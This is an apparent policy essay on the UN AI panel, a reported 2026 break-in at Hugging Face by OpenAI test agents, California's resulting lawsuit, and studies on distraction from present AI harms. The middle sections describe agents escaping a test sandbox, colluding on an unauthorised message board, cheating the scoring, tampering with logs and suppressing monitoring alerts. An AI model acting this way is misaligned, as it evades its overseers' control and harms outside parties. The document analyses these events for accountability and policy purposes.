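| Venturini and Meira's proposal | Community groups, unions, journalists and researchers | Not specified | Governments, if a UN human rights body takes up the case |

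A database that relies on the news will miss harm in a village that no reporter visits and harm to victims who stay silent. In a survey for UN Women, the UN's agency for gender equality, one in four women human rights defenders, activists and journalists said they had experienced AI-assisted violence online. Johnson's *When AI hurts people, who's to blame?* quotes the agency's head, Sima Bahous, as saying that much of this goes "undocumented" and "unreported". The European rule should reveal problems that only a company can see, but it will do less about harm that the company has not noticed or does not admit.

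The proposed mechanism would therefore expand coverage more than it would add power. Like the OECD's monitor, it could not show how common a harm is. It could be useful in court, however, because a dated report that had reached a government or a company would make it harder for either to claim later that it did not know about the harm. The panel looks favourably on larger incident databases and notes that other industries where failures are dangerous keep similar records.

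### Salvaggio on the definition of AI

Eryk Salvaggio, who researches AI and the humanities at the University of Cambridge, objects above all to the panel's definition of AI systems on page 11: "machine systems that, broadly speaking, perceive, learn and act". *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (Salvaggio, 2026) compares this with earlier official definitions. In 2019 the OECD referred to "human-defined objectives" and to systems that people had designed to operate with some autonomy. It dropped both references in 2023. The EU's AI Act restored the word "designed" in 2024. The panel's definition omits that word and does not mention objectives.

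Salvaggio fears that countries without AI researchers of their own will adopt this picture of AI as a "system from nowhere" and overlook the companies behind it. Some of the panel's other sentences have the same fault. For example, it wrote that chatbots "have developed sycophancy" to prolong conversations, which attributes a commercial motive to the chatbots themselves. According to Salvaggio, developers strengthened the tendency when they trained models on human feedback, and executives then released the product.

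Although the definition leaves out developers, the report discusses their role elsewhere. Salvaggio praises one sentence on page 38, in which the panel identified "design and deployment decisions" as the main drivers of harm, and treats it as an exception. But the panel also wrote on page 24 that "AI persuasion is engineered, not inevitable," and stated that many decisions about training data, safeguards and release "sit inside private firms". Salvaggio's criticism about the workers who label data and moderate content is better supported. The panel mentioned data labelling as a part of the supply chain that needs more study but did not discuss the workers' pay or conditions.

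The definition probably does less practical damage than Salvaggio suggests. A government could copy it word for word and still make developers liable, because a law can define AI in one clause and assign liability in another. The EU's definition does not mention human-defined objectives either, yet the AI Act imposes duties and fines on the companies that provide AI systems. The panel's wording may affect how officials think about blame, but Salvaggio offers no evidence that it has.

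Salvaggio also attributes deceptive behaviour in AI models to the prompts and training that engineers gave them. This is an overstatement if it means that engineers can foresee the behaviour. The panel found that nobody has reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems. But unpredictability is a poor excuse for a company that chooses to release a system it cannot predict.

Salvaggio's best point is a comparison with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science. The IPCC states plainly that human activity causes global warming. The AI panel's mandate rules out policy recommendations but not naming causes, so it could likewise state who designed, trained and released a harmful system where the evidence is good enough.

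### The case for a panel that does not prescribe

Defenders of the mandate argue that governments would not have agreed to a stronger panel. Tony Oweke represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI before joining the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, he writes that the developing countries wanted governments to have a say in how the panel was run and who sat on it, while richer countries opposed any government influence. The two sides could not agree on detailed principles, so they passed a vague resolution. Since they could not settle even the panel's procedures, it seems unlikely that they would have let it tell them what to do. The 2025 consensus vote would have been much harder to get for a panel with that power.

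A second defence is that scientists are more believable when they stay out of policy. At the launch, an AFP reporter objected that the IPCC had spent years explaining the science of climate change and "it didn't work". Bengio answered that mixing preferences with facts distorts the facts, and gave the political wrangling over the IPCC's summaries as an example. Governments approve those summaries line by line, whereas the AI panel's findings need no approval from the UN. Ressa added that the lack of prescriptions made the report usable "in Washington and Beijing and Manila". Tech Policy Press' *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* similarly credits shared scientific foundations with making durable action possible.

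Ressa also told reporters that "the prescribing happens next week in Geneva", at the Global Dialogue. That overstated the Dialogue's role. The United Nations FAQ describes it as "not a regulatory or enforcement body", and it is a place for governments to compare approaches and look for agreement. The panel therefore passes its findings to a forum that, like the panel itself, cannot order anyone to act. Any binding decision has to come from governments or from a treaty they have yet to write.

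UN leaders did not use the panel as a reason for delay. Guterres had told governments not to wait, and at the launch he said, "We can no longer say we did not know." Opening the Dialogue five days later, he described AI as an experiment on society "without a plan and without consent", according to the United Nations' *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*. Johnson reports that panel member Sonia Livingstone, speaking for herself in Geneva, insisted that the evidence of AI-linked rights violations was "much more compelling" than the evidence of benefits. This went further than the panel's text, which aims for balance between the two.

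The dispute over the panel's independence is mostly about disclosure. The panel's donors are the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, whose money originally came from technology. Tucker and colleagues objected that the panel had not published the amounts, any conditions attached to them, or its members' declarations of interest, though they stressed that this was not evidence of capture. Members must disclose their interests, but the public cannot read the declarations. The European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database, while an IPCC committee reviews them in confidence. Members' interests matter because four of them, by Oweke's count, work mainly for big American technology companies. Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI* (2026) named one from Google DeepMind and one from Microsoft. Ahmed's *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts'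 of Interest* (September 2026) reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. None of this proves that money changed a finding, but publishing the declarations would take little effort and would make the suspicion easier to test.

### Guterres's one-year deadline

On 23 November 2026, at the end of a summit on AI safety in Barbados, Guterres called on governments to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight. The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reported that governments could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight. Guterres also wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).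 Venturini and Meira's mechanism would help little with near misses, because while residents can report dry wells, often only a company's own staff will know that an AI agent almost did something dangerous.

Almost five months after telling governments not to wait, Guterres said in Barbados that protections were still fragmented and that governments were too often "playing catch-up", according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Disagreement seems a more likely reason for this than a lack of scientific evidence. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) reported that executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX had urged a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta wanted to press ahead at full speed. In September President Trump had brought executives together to sign an agreement that relied mainly on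 self-regulation.

The measures Guterres outlined are meant to prevent harm and would not compensate people already harmed by AI. The panel's next report and the second Global Dialogue fall in May 2027, about halfway to his deadline and after he has left office.

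## The OpenAI break-in at Hugging Face as a research finding and as a legal case

In September 2026, the UN panel issued a brief on a single event, a break-in by OpenAI's AI agents at Hugging Face. California sued OpenAI over the same event in November. Because scientists and government lawyers were working on the same facts within four months of each other, the case can be used to check whether the study delayed accountability or helped it.

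### What happened in July

AI agents are programs that use an AI model and other software to carry out tasks with little human direction. In July OpenAI was testing how well its agents could do cybersecurity tasks, with some of their usual safeguards reduced. The agents got out of a supposedly isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, without anyone directing the individual steps. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reported that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to the state's complaint.

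The known damage was small. Hugging Face said the intruders had accessed five customer datasets. *On the Loose* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) points out that the agents ran on OpenAI's computers throughout, so no model had copied itself out of the company's reach. According to Slabe's *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (2026), the agents also hacked at least one other company. Anthropic then checked its test records and found three intrusions that nobody there had noticed, and Meta disclosed a similar case.

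Hugging Face reported the intrusion first. According to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*, OpenAI confirmed five days later, on 21 July, that its agents were responsible. In a report on 26 August, OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot" and said it was isolating its tests better, tightening limits on internet access and adding monitoring.

### METR's investigation

OpenAI brought in METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Two METR employees and one from Redwood worked on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days, according to METR's text in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They mostly studied the week from 7 to 13 July. OpenAI could redact what they published, but they stated that, apart from the removals they noted, it had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

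The investigators found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep separate, had used an unauthorised message board. Around 700 of them joined the attack. Greenblatt (2026) wrote in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that within four hours the agents had found a universal way to cheat on the test. They then worked together for days to get the scoring system to accept the cheats, including by trying to tamper with logs.

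This is a lot of detail for six days' work, but it mostly concerns the agents. It does not establish who at OpenAI approved the test or whether anyone ignored an alert. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* reports that METR had said explicitly that its review would cover a specific set of questions and would not be a full root-cause investigation. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that, soon after OpenAI's disclosure, METR had also urged AI companies to log such incidents and have independent researchers investigate or review the most serious ones.

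### What the UN panel concluded

The UN Scientific Panel on AI published its brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, on 21 September. The brief draws on the two companies' disclosures, METR's findings and wider research; the panel did not investigate the break-in itself. The panel regarded the incident as an unusually clear real-world warning of one way people could lose control of AI, in which capable agents pursue goals that conflict with what people intended. Researchers call this conflict *misalignment*.

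The panel defined loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. This is broader than the definition in the International AI Safety Report, which applies only when there is no clear way to regain control. Under the panel's definition, a company could lose control of its agents for two days and then regain it.

The UN Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) draws two lessons from the break-in. The immediate lesson is that "basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked" and that safeguards are not keeping pace with what the agents can do. The graver one is that agents trained with today's methods may develop their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. If so, better security might not be enough once agents understand the safeguards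 and can plan around them.

The panel gave no probability or date for a severe loss of control, but it did not treat this uncertainty as a sign that AI systems will stay controllable. In keeping with its mandate, it made no recommendations, but it described how other dangerous industries manage risk, for example through incident reporting and independent scrutiny in aviation.

Those who spoke for the panel differed in tone. The day after the brief came out, AFP's *Facts Over Fear* (2026) reported that the panel was warning against "apocalyptic" rhetoric about AI. A day later Bengio gave the Security Council speech about escaped agents. Someone can find the break-in alarming and still think talk of doom is unhelpful, but governments had to work out for themselves how alarmed to be. The brief says that some experts find human extinction plausible while others think it highly unlikely.

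### Liability for AI agents

The panel also discussed civil liability, the legal responsibility to pay for harm one has caused, and called it "one established way to place some costs of unsafe activity on those responsible". It noted that liability gives companies a reason to prevent harm and suggested that insurers could strengthen that incentive. But it saw difficulties with causation, reasonable care, and losses too large for a single firm to cover.

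Causation is difficult to prove. A claimant normally has to show that the defendant's conduct led to the loss, but Pinsent Masons, a law firm, reports the concern that nobody may be able to establish how an AI system reached its output, particularly when several companies developed and trained it. If one company trains a model, a second adapts it and a third uses it to run a warehouse, each can blame the other two when the system attacks a supplier. The break-in at Hugging Face is much simpler because OpenAI developed the models, ran the test and has acknowledged that its agents were responsible.

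Reasonable care means what a careful company would have done in the same position. The panel's two lessons support different conclusions about whether OpenAI met that standard. If OpenAI overlooked basic security, a claimant has a straightforward argument that it was careless. But if nobody yet knows how to train agents that reliably follow instructions, even a careful developer might have had a break-in. A court might still decide that a careful company that could not control its agents would not have run the test at all. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks whether negligence law is adequate when reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk. Under that law, someone harmed by a careful company usually gets no compensation. A legislature could instead impose strict liability, so that the company pays whether or not it was careful.

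Liability may stop working when losses are too large for a company to pay. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters that would bankrupt the company responsible and exceed any plausible insurance. A company worth $100 billion has little financial reason to guard against a $1 trillion disaster more carefully than a $100 billion one, because either would ruin it. The July break-in was not a disaster of this kind.

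The panel's difficulties are therefore real, but only the question of reasonable care seems to present much of an obstacle in this case.

### The charge that the panel let OpenAI off

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, accuse the panel of turning corporate misconduct into a technical puzzle. They argue that the break-in was a familiar failure of secure design and oversight that happened to involve an agent. The system had a fixed goal, no legitimate way to reach it and weak rules, so they see its harmful shortcuts as the logical result of those conditions rather than a failure of the system. They conclude that "liability for corporate misbehavior already suffices as grounds for action", without a contested theory about catastrophe.

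Tucker and colleagues also object to the panel's language, such as its statement that agents had willingly risked getting no reward for the benefit of the group. They reply that a model's written reasoning shows only which words were plausible given its training and instructions, and that readers should not treat it as evidence of intentions. They think the panel's wording moves the blame from the company to the machine.

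The panel did criticise OpenAI. It said that basic security had been neglected and, in a note in the brief, that the agents' behaviour follows from "deliberate corporate choices about training, evaluation and deployment". Tucker and colleagues quote the note but regard it as a disclaimer that the panel then did not follow. They are probably right about the emphasis, since the panel focused mostly on alignment and technical controls.

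Their claim that the system did what OpenAI built it to do is harder to accept. According to a passage quoted in a reader's comment on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, at least one agent judged another agent's activity malicious and declined to take part, so the set-up did not make every agent join in. Chance variation in a model's output might explain the difference, but then OpenAI was running a test whose outcome it could not predict. That is both a fair criticism of the company and a technical finding.

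Other supporters of liability doubt that existing law goes far enough. Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, calls for three legal changes. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, sees essential gaps, especially for model developers. Slabe wants a new corporate crime for preventable harm by AI agents. In Britain, by contrast, a legal taskforce considers English common law flexible enough to deal with harm from AI, although it expects disputes to center on evidence and causation, according to A&O Shearman's *AI liability no regulation no caselaw no problem for English law*. Tucker and colleagues could accept much of this, because existing law may justify a lawsuit even if it doesn't deter every company.

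### California's lawsuit

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. The suit relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. Neither law was written for AI, so Tucker and colleagues were right that a government could act under existing law.

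Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested its models "without the safeguards and monitoring necessary to adequately protect the public" (AFP, *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). The state also accuses the company of ignoring warning signs and misleading the public about safety. The state says OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had told the public about only 27 such incidents. According to Huo's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), Bonta considers the July attack "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security practices.

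The state wants court orders that would make OpenAI stop the alleged practices and remove the danger to the public. It also wants OpenAI to return any money it obtained improperly, give up profits from the alleged violations, and pay $2,500 per violation for each defendant. The total penalty depends heavily on what counts as a violation. It would be $400,000, a trivial sum for a company of this size, if each of 80 incidents counted once against both defendants, but it could be enormous if every misled customer counted. These remedies do not include damages for Hugging Face, which would have to bring its own suit.

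OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the state appeared to be singling the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He also said that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards, and that it would keep working with the attorney general (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). In early December the case was less than three weeks old, and the state's claims were still allegations.

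Pusateri's reply partly supports Tucker and colleagues. A company that describes its agents' misconduct as an industry-wide scientific problem makes its own choices look less important. But this is a weak defence by itself, because American courts do not treat common industry practice as proof of reasonable care. The intrusions that Anthropic found came from test environments that staff had failed to seal because of a "misunderstanding", which suggests that the labs may have shared ordinary carelessness as well as a hard scientific problem.

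### What the court would need to know

The state's case makes different demands on technical evidence in different places.

| Part of the case | Question for the court | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading statements about safety | Did OpenAI tell the public something different from what it knew? | Public statements and internal records |
| Inadequate safeguards | Could OpenAI have foreseen the attack, and what would a careful developer have done? | Earlier incidents, the agents' behaviour, security practice at other labs |
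| Court-ordered changes | What would prevent another attack? | Research on training, monitoring and isolated testing |

The accusation of misleading the public depends least on science. A judge can compare 27 disclosed incidents with more than 80 acknowledged ones without a theory of why agents misbehave, provided both figures cover the same kind of incident. Tucker and colleagues are right that the law does not need the panel for this part of the case.

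Foreseeability is different because it depends on what OpenAI's staff knew. The panel reported that agents had bypassed network restrictions and communicated across supposedly separate tests between May and July, so some of the trouble started well before the attack. If the staff knew about it in May, they can hardly claim that the events of July surprised them. METR and the panel could not compel the company to reveal what its staff knew, but the state has a subpoena. The lawyers who read the records will still need someone to explain whether the activity in May was a serious warning or a common glitch.

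Research on loss of control may help the state, though Tucker and colleagues regard the panel's interest in this risk as a diversion from corporate responsibility. Bengio said in the panel's press release that researchers had "long warned" about the combination of a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. A prosecutor could use a published warning that a company did not act on as evidence that it should have known better. OpenAI could cite the same research to argue that no available safeguard would have been enough.

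There is good evidence that the suit uses technical findings. According to Boone, Bonta cites OpenAI's own report from early October that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. He also cites a research report from a month later, in which OpenAI found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Both appeared after the attack, so they do not show what OpenAI knew in July. They are more useful for showing that the danger continues and that a court order is needed. The state's figure of about 700 attackers matches METR and Redwood's.

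The complaint even uses the kind of language that Tucker and colleagues dislike. Bonta accuses OpenAI of developing models that disobey instructions, "cheat on tasks" and "attempt to deceive monitors". The state uses these descriptions to blame OpenAI rather than the models, arguing that the company was wrong to develop and test them as it did.

### Whether study held up the lawsuit

Judging by the dates, California does not appear to have waited for the scientists. A group of state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records before METR's review. Bonta's office announced its investigation in September and served a subpoena on 30 September, nine days after the UN panel's brief. It sued less than seven weeks later, which is quick for a case this complex. METR's findings were public before the state began drafting its complaint, and they probably saved it some work. The brief's contribution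 is harder to see, because it relied on evidence that others had already published.

Lawsuits may also discourage research into AI risks. Ramakrishnan, writing in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, argues that the threat of liability can be expected to deter AI developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, a serious problem because society depends on the same developers to find them. In its complaint, California uses OpenAI's published research against the company but also accuses it of disclosing too few incidents, so other AI companies may conclude that neither publishing nor keeping quiet is safe. It is too early to tell how they will respond.

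Governments could reduce the problem by requiring disclosure, but current rules have gaps. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that the EU's reporting requirement has important limitations and that American state laws may be ill-equipped for events like this one. It cites a breach of an Australian government health portal in June 2026, which came to light only after the Hugging Face case.

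Compulsory investigation would go further. The reader who commented on METR's findings objected to the restrictive terms OpenAI had set for METR's investigators. The reader suggested that the law should make companies submit to outside investigation after a serious enough incident, with the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has after an American plane crash. The NTSB model also partly answers Ramakrishnan's worry. American law keeps the board's conclusions about the cause of a crash out of suits for damages, although lawyers may use its investigators' factual findings. Under a similar rule for AI, engineers could speak more freely about what went wrong, but victims suing for damages would have to prove the cause themselves.

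## Experiments on whether warnings about future AI crowd out present harms

Critics who say that warnings about future AI crowd out present harms object to choices like the UN panel's decision to spend its September brief on loss of control. They argue that attention, money and political effort are limited, so whatever goes to speculative risks cannot go to people whom AI is harming now. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* wrote, "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today" (quoted in *Big bang, low bar*). Britain's House of Lords similarly said that fears for human existence were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

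### What would have to be true

Limited attention does not make the claim true by itself. Someone who spends ten minutes reading about rogue AI may have taken them from the sports pages. For warnings about the future to leave victims of present harms worse off, four things would have to hold:

- The warnings attract attention, money or effort.
- Much of this comes out of work on AI's present harms, and not out of unrelated subjects.
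- The loss is big enough to leave some people with less protection or compensation.
- The warnings cause the loss. An agency might also drop discrimination because a new government dislikes the subject.

Warnings about future AI could instead increase concern about present harms. People who hear that AI may kill everyone might become more suspicious of AI in general, including the program that screens their job application.

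### The survey experiments

The best evidence on public opinion comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, by Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich. In 2024 they ran three online experiments with 10,800 people, each of whom took part in only one. They recruited participants through the survey platform Prolific and balanced them for ideology and gender. Study 1, in February, had 3,000 Americans. Study 2, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

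Each study had four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a few lines of text, about existential risk, which in this debate usually means the risk of human extinction. Another read about immediate harms such as bias, and a third about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten the headlines from real ones in the style of the *New York Times*, so that they would differ in topic but not style.

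Participants then rated statements about what AI might do. In Study 1 they rated AI's *capability*, meaning how likely it was to cause a problem or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question combined two things, so in Study 2 they asked separately about *likelihood* (whether the problem would happen within ten years) and *impact* (how significant it would be if it did). Study 3 used all three measures. The table gives the effects of reading the existential-risk headlines.

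| What people rated | Study | Scale | Change in rating | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability to cause immediate harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
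| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A P value is the probability of getting a result at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually look for one below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their P values because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests a few will fall below 0.05 by luck.

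The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale, but did not generally make them less concerned about immediate harms. Six of the seven changes in ratings of immediate harms were increases, although only the one in Study 1 is clearly distinguishable from chance. In Study 3, people rated immediate harms above existential risks on both capability and likelihood, and about equal to them on impact.

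The fall of 0.42 points in Study 2 is the only result that fits the critics' claim, and it narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. When Hoes and Gilardi repeated the question in Study 3, they found a small rise. The range calculated from their published figures runs from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so a fall as large as the one in Study 2 looks unlikely, at least among Americans. Half the participants in Study 2 were British, and each person rated only one randomly chosen statement of each kind, which may explain some of the difference. The paper's title is a little firmer than its text, which reports no "consistent evidence" of systematic distraction. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present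 problems, which seems about right.

No outside team appears to have repeated the experiments. The closest later work is *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), which tested campaign messages on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, and messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. The study did not test whether hearing one message weakens concern about another. But if warnings of extinction have little effect on the public, they probably do not draw much attention away from other issues.

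Rating scales also don't capture scarcity well, because a participant can give both dangers a nine, while a legislator with one free afternoon has to choose between two hearings. Reading five headlines once is also very different from months of news coverage. Some readers have nevertheless treated the experiments as conclusive. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, says that Hoes checked the distraction claim and it "simply is not true". *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people humanise chatbots, is more careful. It counts the experiments as evidence against a simple distraction effect in individuals, but considers the question still open for institutions' agendas, funding, expertise and regulatory attention.

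### The distraction argument, premise by premise

Philosophers have tested the claim differently, by writing out the argument and looking for evidence against each step. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) assembled their version from newspaper articles, blog posts and interviews. Uuk is not a neutral party, because he works at the Future of Life Institute, which called in 2023 for a six-month pause in AI development.

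In their reconstruction, talk of existential risk has four effects, and these effects distract from present harms. They dispute each one:

- **It increases hype and investment.** Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion. But they find no evidence that fear of extinction caused this, and think it simpler to suppose that ChatGPT caused both the investment and the fear.
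- **It lets technology executives dominate policy debates and argue for self-regulation.** They reply that executives already had influence because of their money and power. Industries such as tobacco have usually played down the risks of their products.
- **It lets companies steer public discussion towards the future.** They point out that companies also worry about present harms that damage their brands. In 2024 Google took an image generator offline after it produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures.
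- **It leads politicians to legislate about future AI.** In 2024 California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk, and President Biden's 2023 executive order covered bias, fraud and lost jobs.

They also deny that these effects would amount to distraction, since attention to one problem does not always reduce attention to another. They concede there could be "some" distraction. For example, people worried about bias may want developers to clean the training data, while people worried about extinction may consider that ineffective.

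Swoboda and colleagues are convincing on investment, but less so on the rest. Any one of the four effects would be enough to draw attention away from present harms, and they accept that companies could cause some distraction by talking only about systems that do not exist yet. Their political examples are also out of date, because the Trump administration began dismantling Biden's AI policies after the 2024 election, as Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) recount in *Regulating AI*. Their claim that interest in and funding for AI ethics held up relies on a single analysis from 2023, which can cover only the first few months after the extinction statement of that May.

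### Grants, laws and official reports

Grant totals are a more direct measure than opinion, but the available figures are incomplete. In October 2025 ten American foundations pledged $500 million over five years, an average of $100 million a year, to give people a say in AI's future, according to MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*. Much less has gone out so far. Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists recipients including a group that wants to hold technology companies accountable for economic harms. One AI safety research organisation alone secured more than $30 million in commitments in 2025 (*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, 2026).

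These sums are not strictly comparable, since a commitment may cover several years and the foundations also make grants of their own. But the money appears to come from different donors. FAR.AI's main backers include Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, none of which is among the foundations behind Humanity AI. To show displacement, a critic would need to find a donor who moved money from work on present harms to work on future ones, or who would have funded work on present harms if nobody had mentioned extinction.

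Legislative counts are better, at least for the United States. Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, used a language model to classify 684 federal AI documents from January 2020 to January 2026 by the risks they mention. For the states, the Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) sorted bills by subject. *2025 State of State AI Policy* counted the laws enacted in 2025, and Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, counted those enacted in the first half of 2026.

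| What was counted | Present harms | Future or catastrophic risks |
|---|---|---|
| 684 federal documents (Hung and colleagues) | Fraud and scams: 160; discrimination: 87 | Dangerous capabilities: 123; AI pursuing its own goals: 38 |
| State bills, 2025 (Future of Privacy Forum) | High-risk automated decisions: 11.7%; employment: 9.6%; health: 8.8% | AI safety: 5.4%; frontier and foundation models: 2.9% |
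| 144 state laws, 2025 (*2025 State of State AI Policy*) | Deepfakes: 67 | Frontier AI safety: 2 |
| 109 state laws, to 1 July 2026 (Brennen) | Companion chatbots: 14 | One narrow protection for whistleblowers at frontier developers |

American legislators have clearly not abandoned present harms to focus on rogue AI, but the federal figures need careful reading. One document can count under several risks, and a bill that never passed counts as much as a major executive order. General laws, including those against discrimination, are mostly missing. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository, whose classifications Hung and colleagues used, the model tends to mark a risk as covered when a document merely uses the language of governance. The division between present and future risks is also debatable. Both camps worry about competition that pushes developers or states to release unsafe systems,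 which was the fourth most frequently mentioned risk, appearing in 251 documents.

A total can also hide the loss of a particular subject. Brennen reports the "near total collapse" of broad protection against algorithmic discrimination in 2026, when Colorado heavily cut back the law it had passed two years earlier. Critics of the focus on extinction had feared exactly this kind of loss, but frontier safety did not take the place of discrimination. The subjects that gained were mostly other present concerns, such as children's use of chatbots, health insurers' use of AI and the electricity bills of people who live near data centres. Brennen thinks federal pressure may have shaped this shift. In December 2025 President Trump ordered a task force to challenge burdensome state AI laws, but listed child safety and data centres among the subjects the federal government should leave to the states.

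Migineishvili and colleagues examined official reports by AI committees in 18 states and found that they emphasised AI's benefits over its risks and tended to discuss the risks briefly. If these reports gave little space to present harms, such as those caused by a faulty benefits program, the reason was probably enthusiasm about AI rather than fear of it.

### Displacement inside institutions

The critics' best reply is that researchers should look for crowding out in governance agendas, which a fairly small number of officials, funders and senior researchers set, rather than in public opinion or nationwide totals. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, cited in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, argue that influential agendas can make already documented harms less visible. If an institute has money for ten evaluators and its director hires ten specialists in biological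 weapons, nobody there will test welfare software, however worried the public is about it.

Some numerical evidence supports this. Franklin (2026), in *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, scored 21 governance instruments on 29 risks, from 0 for no mention to 3 for provisions with enforcement. The average was 0.64, and economic and social risks were almost entirely unaddressed. The alignment and control of AI systems was the highest-scoring category, at 1.04. This is one person's scoring of a small selection of instruments, but the result is the opposite of the federal count, in which AI pursuing its own goals was among the less frequently mentioned risks. The two may differ because a few prominent frameworks concentrate on advanced AI, while hundreds of ordinary bills deal with fraud and deepfakes. Franklin explains the scores by arguing that governance follows what institutions can already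 do. AI laboratories already work on alignment, whereas protecting displaced workers would need labour ministries, schools and welfare systems to act together.

The clearest documented case of crowding out is the International AI Safety Report, which in 2026 dropped bias and several other present harms to make room for frontier risks. This displacement happened within a document of limited length, and the UN panel did little to make up for the lost coverage of discrimination.

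The British and American institutes stopped working on bias, but this is weaker evidence of crowding out because fear of extinction does not seem to have driven the change. Both governments had other priorities and might have dropped the subject even if nobody had signed a statement about extinction.

Budgets and staff hours by subject, before and after each change of remit, would settle much of this, but nobody seems to have published them. Even then, a fall in the hours a testing institute spends on bias would not show that victims had lost protection, since these institutes mostly cannot issue orders. Figures from agencies that can, such as civil rights offices and consumer regulators, would be more telling. If those agencies had lost investigators to work on future AI, people with complaints about biased software would be waiting longer for an investigation.

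## California's frontier AI law and the demand for evidence

People who work on present harms and people who fear future disasters can both be impatient with study, but in California the impatience came mostly from the second group. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill on catastrophic AI risks in 2024 and asked for better evidence. Experts then studied the subject for most of a year, and Newsom signed a narrower law. The case is a good test of whether study delays action because the legislature had already passed a bill when the governor called for the study.

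### From the veto to the law

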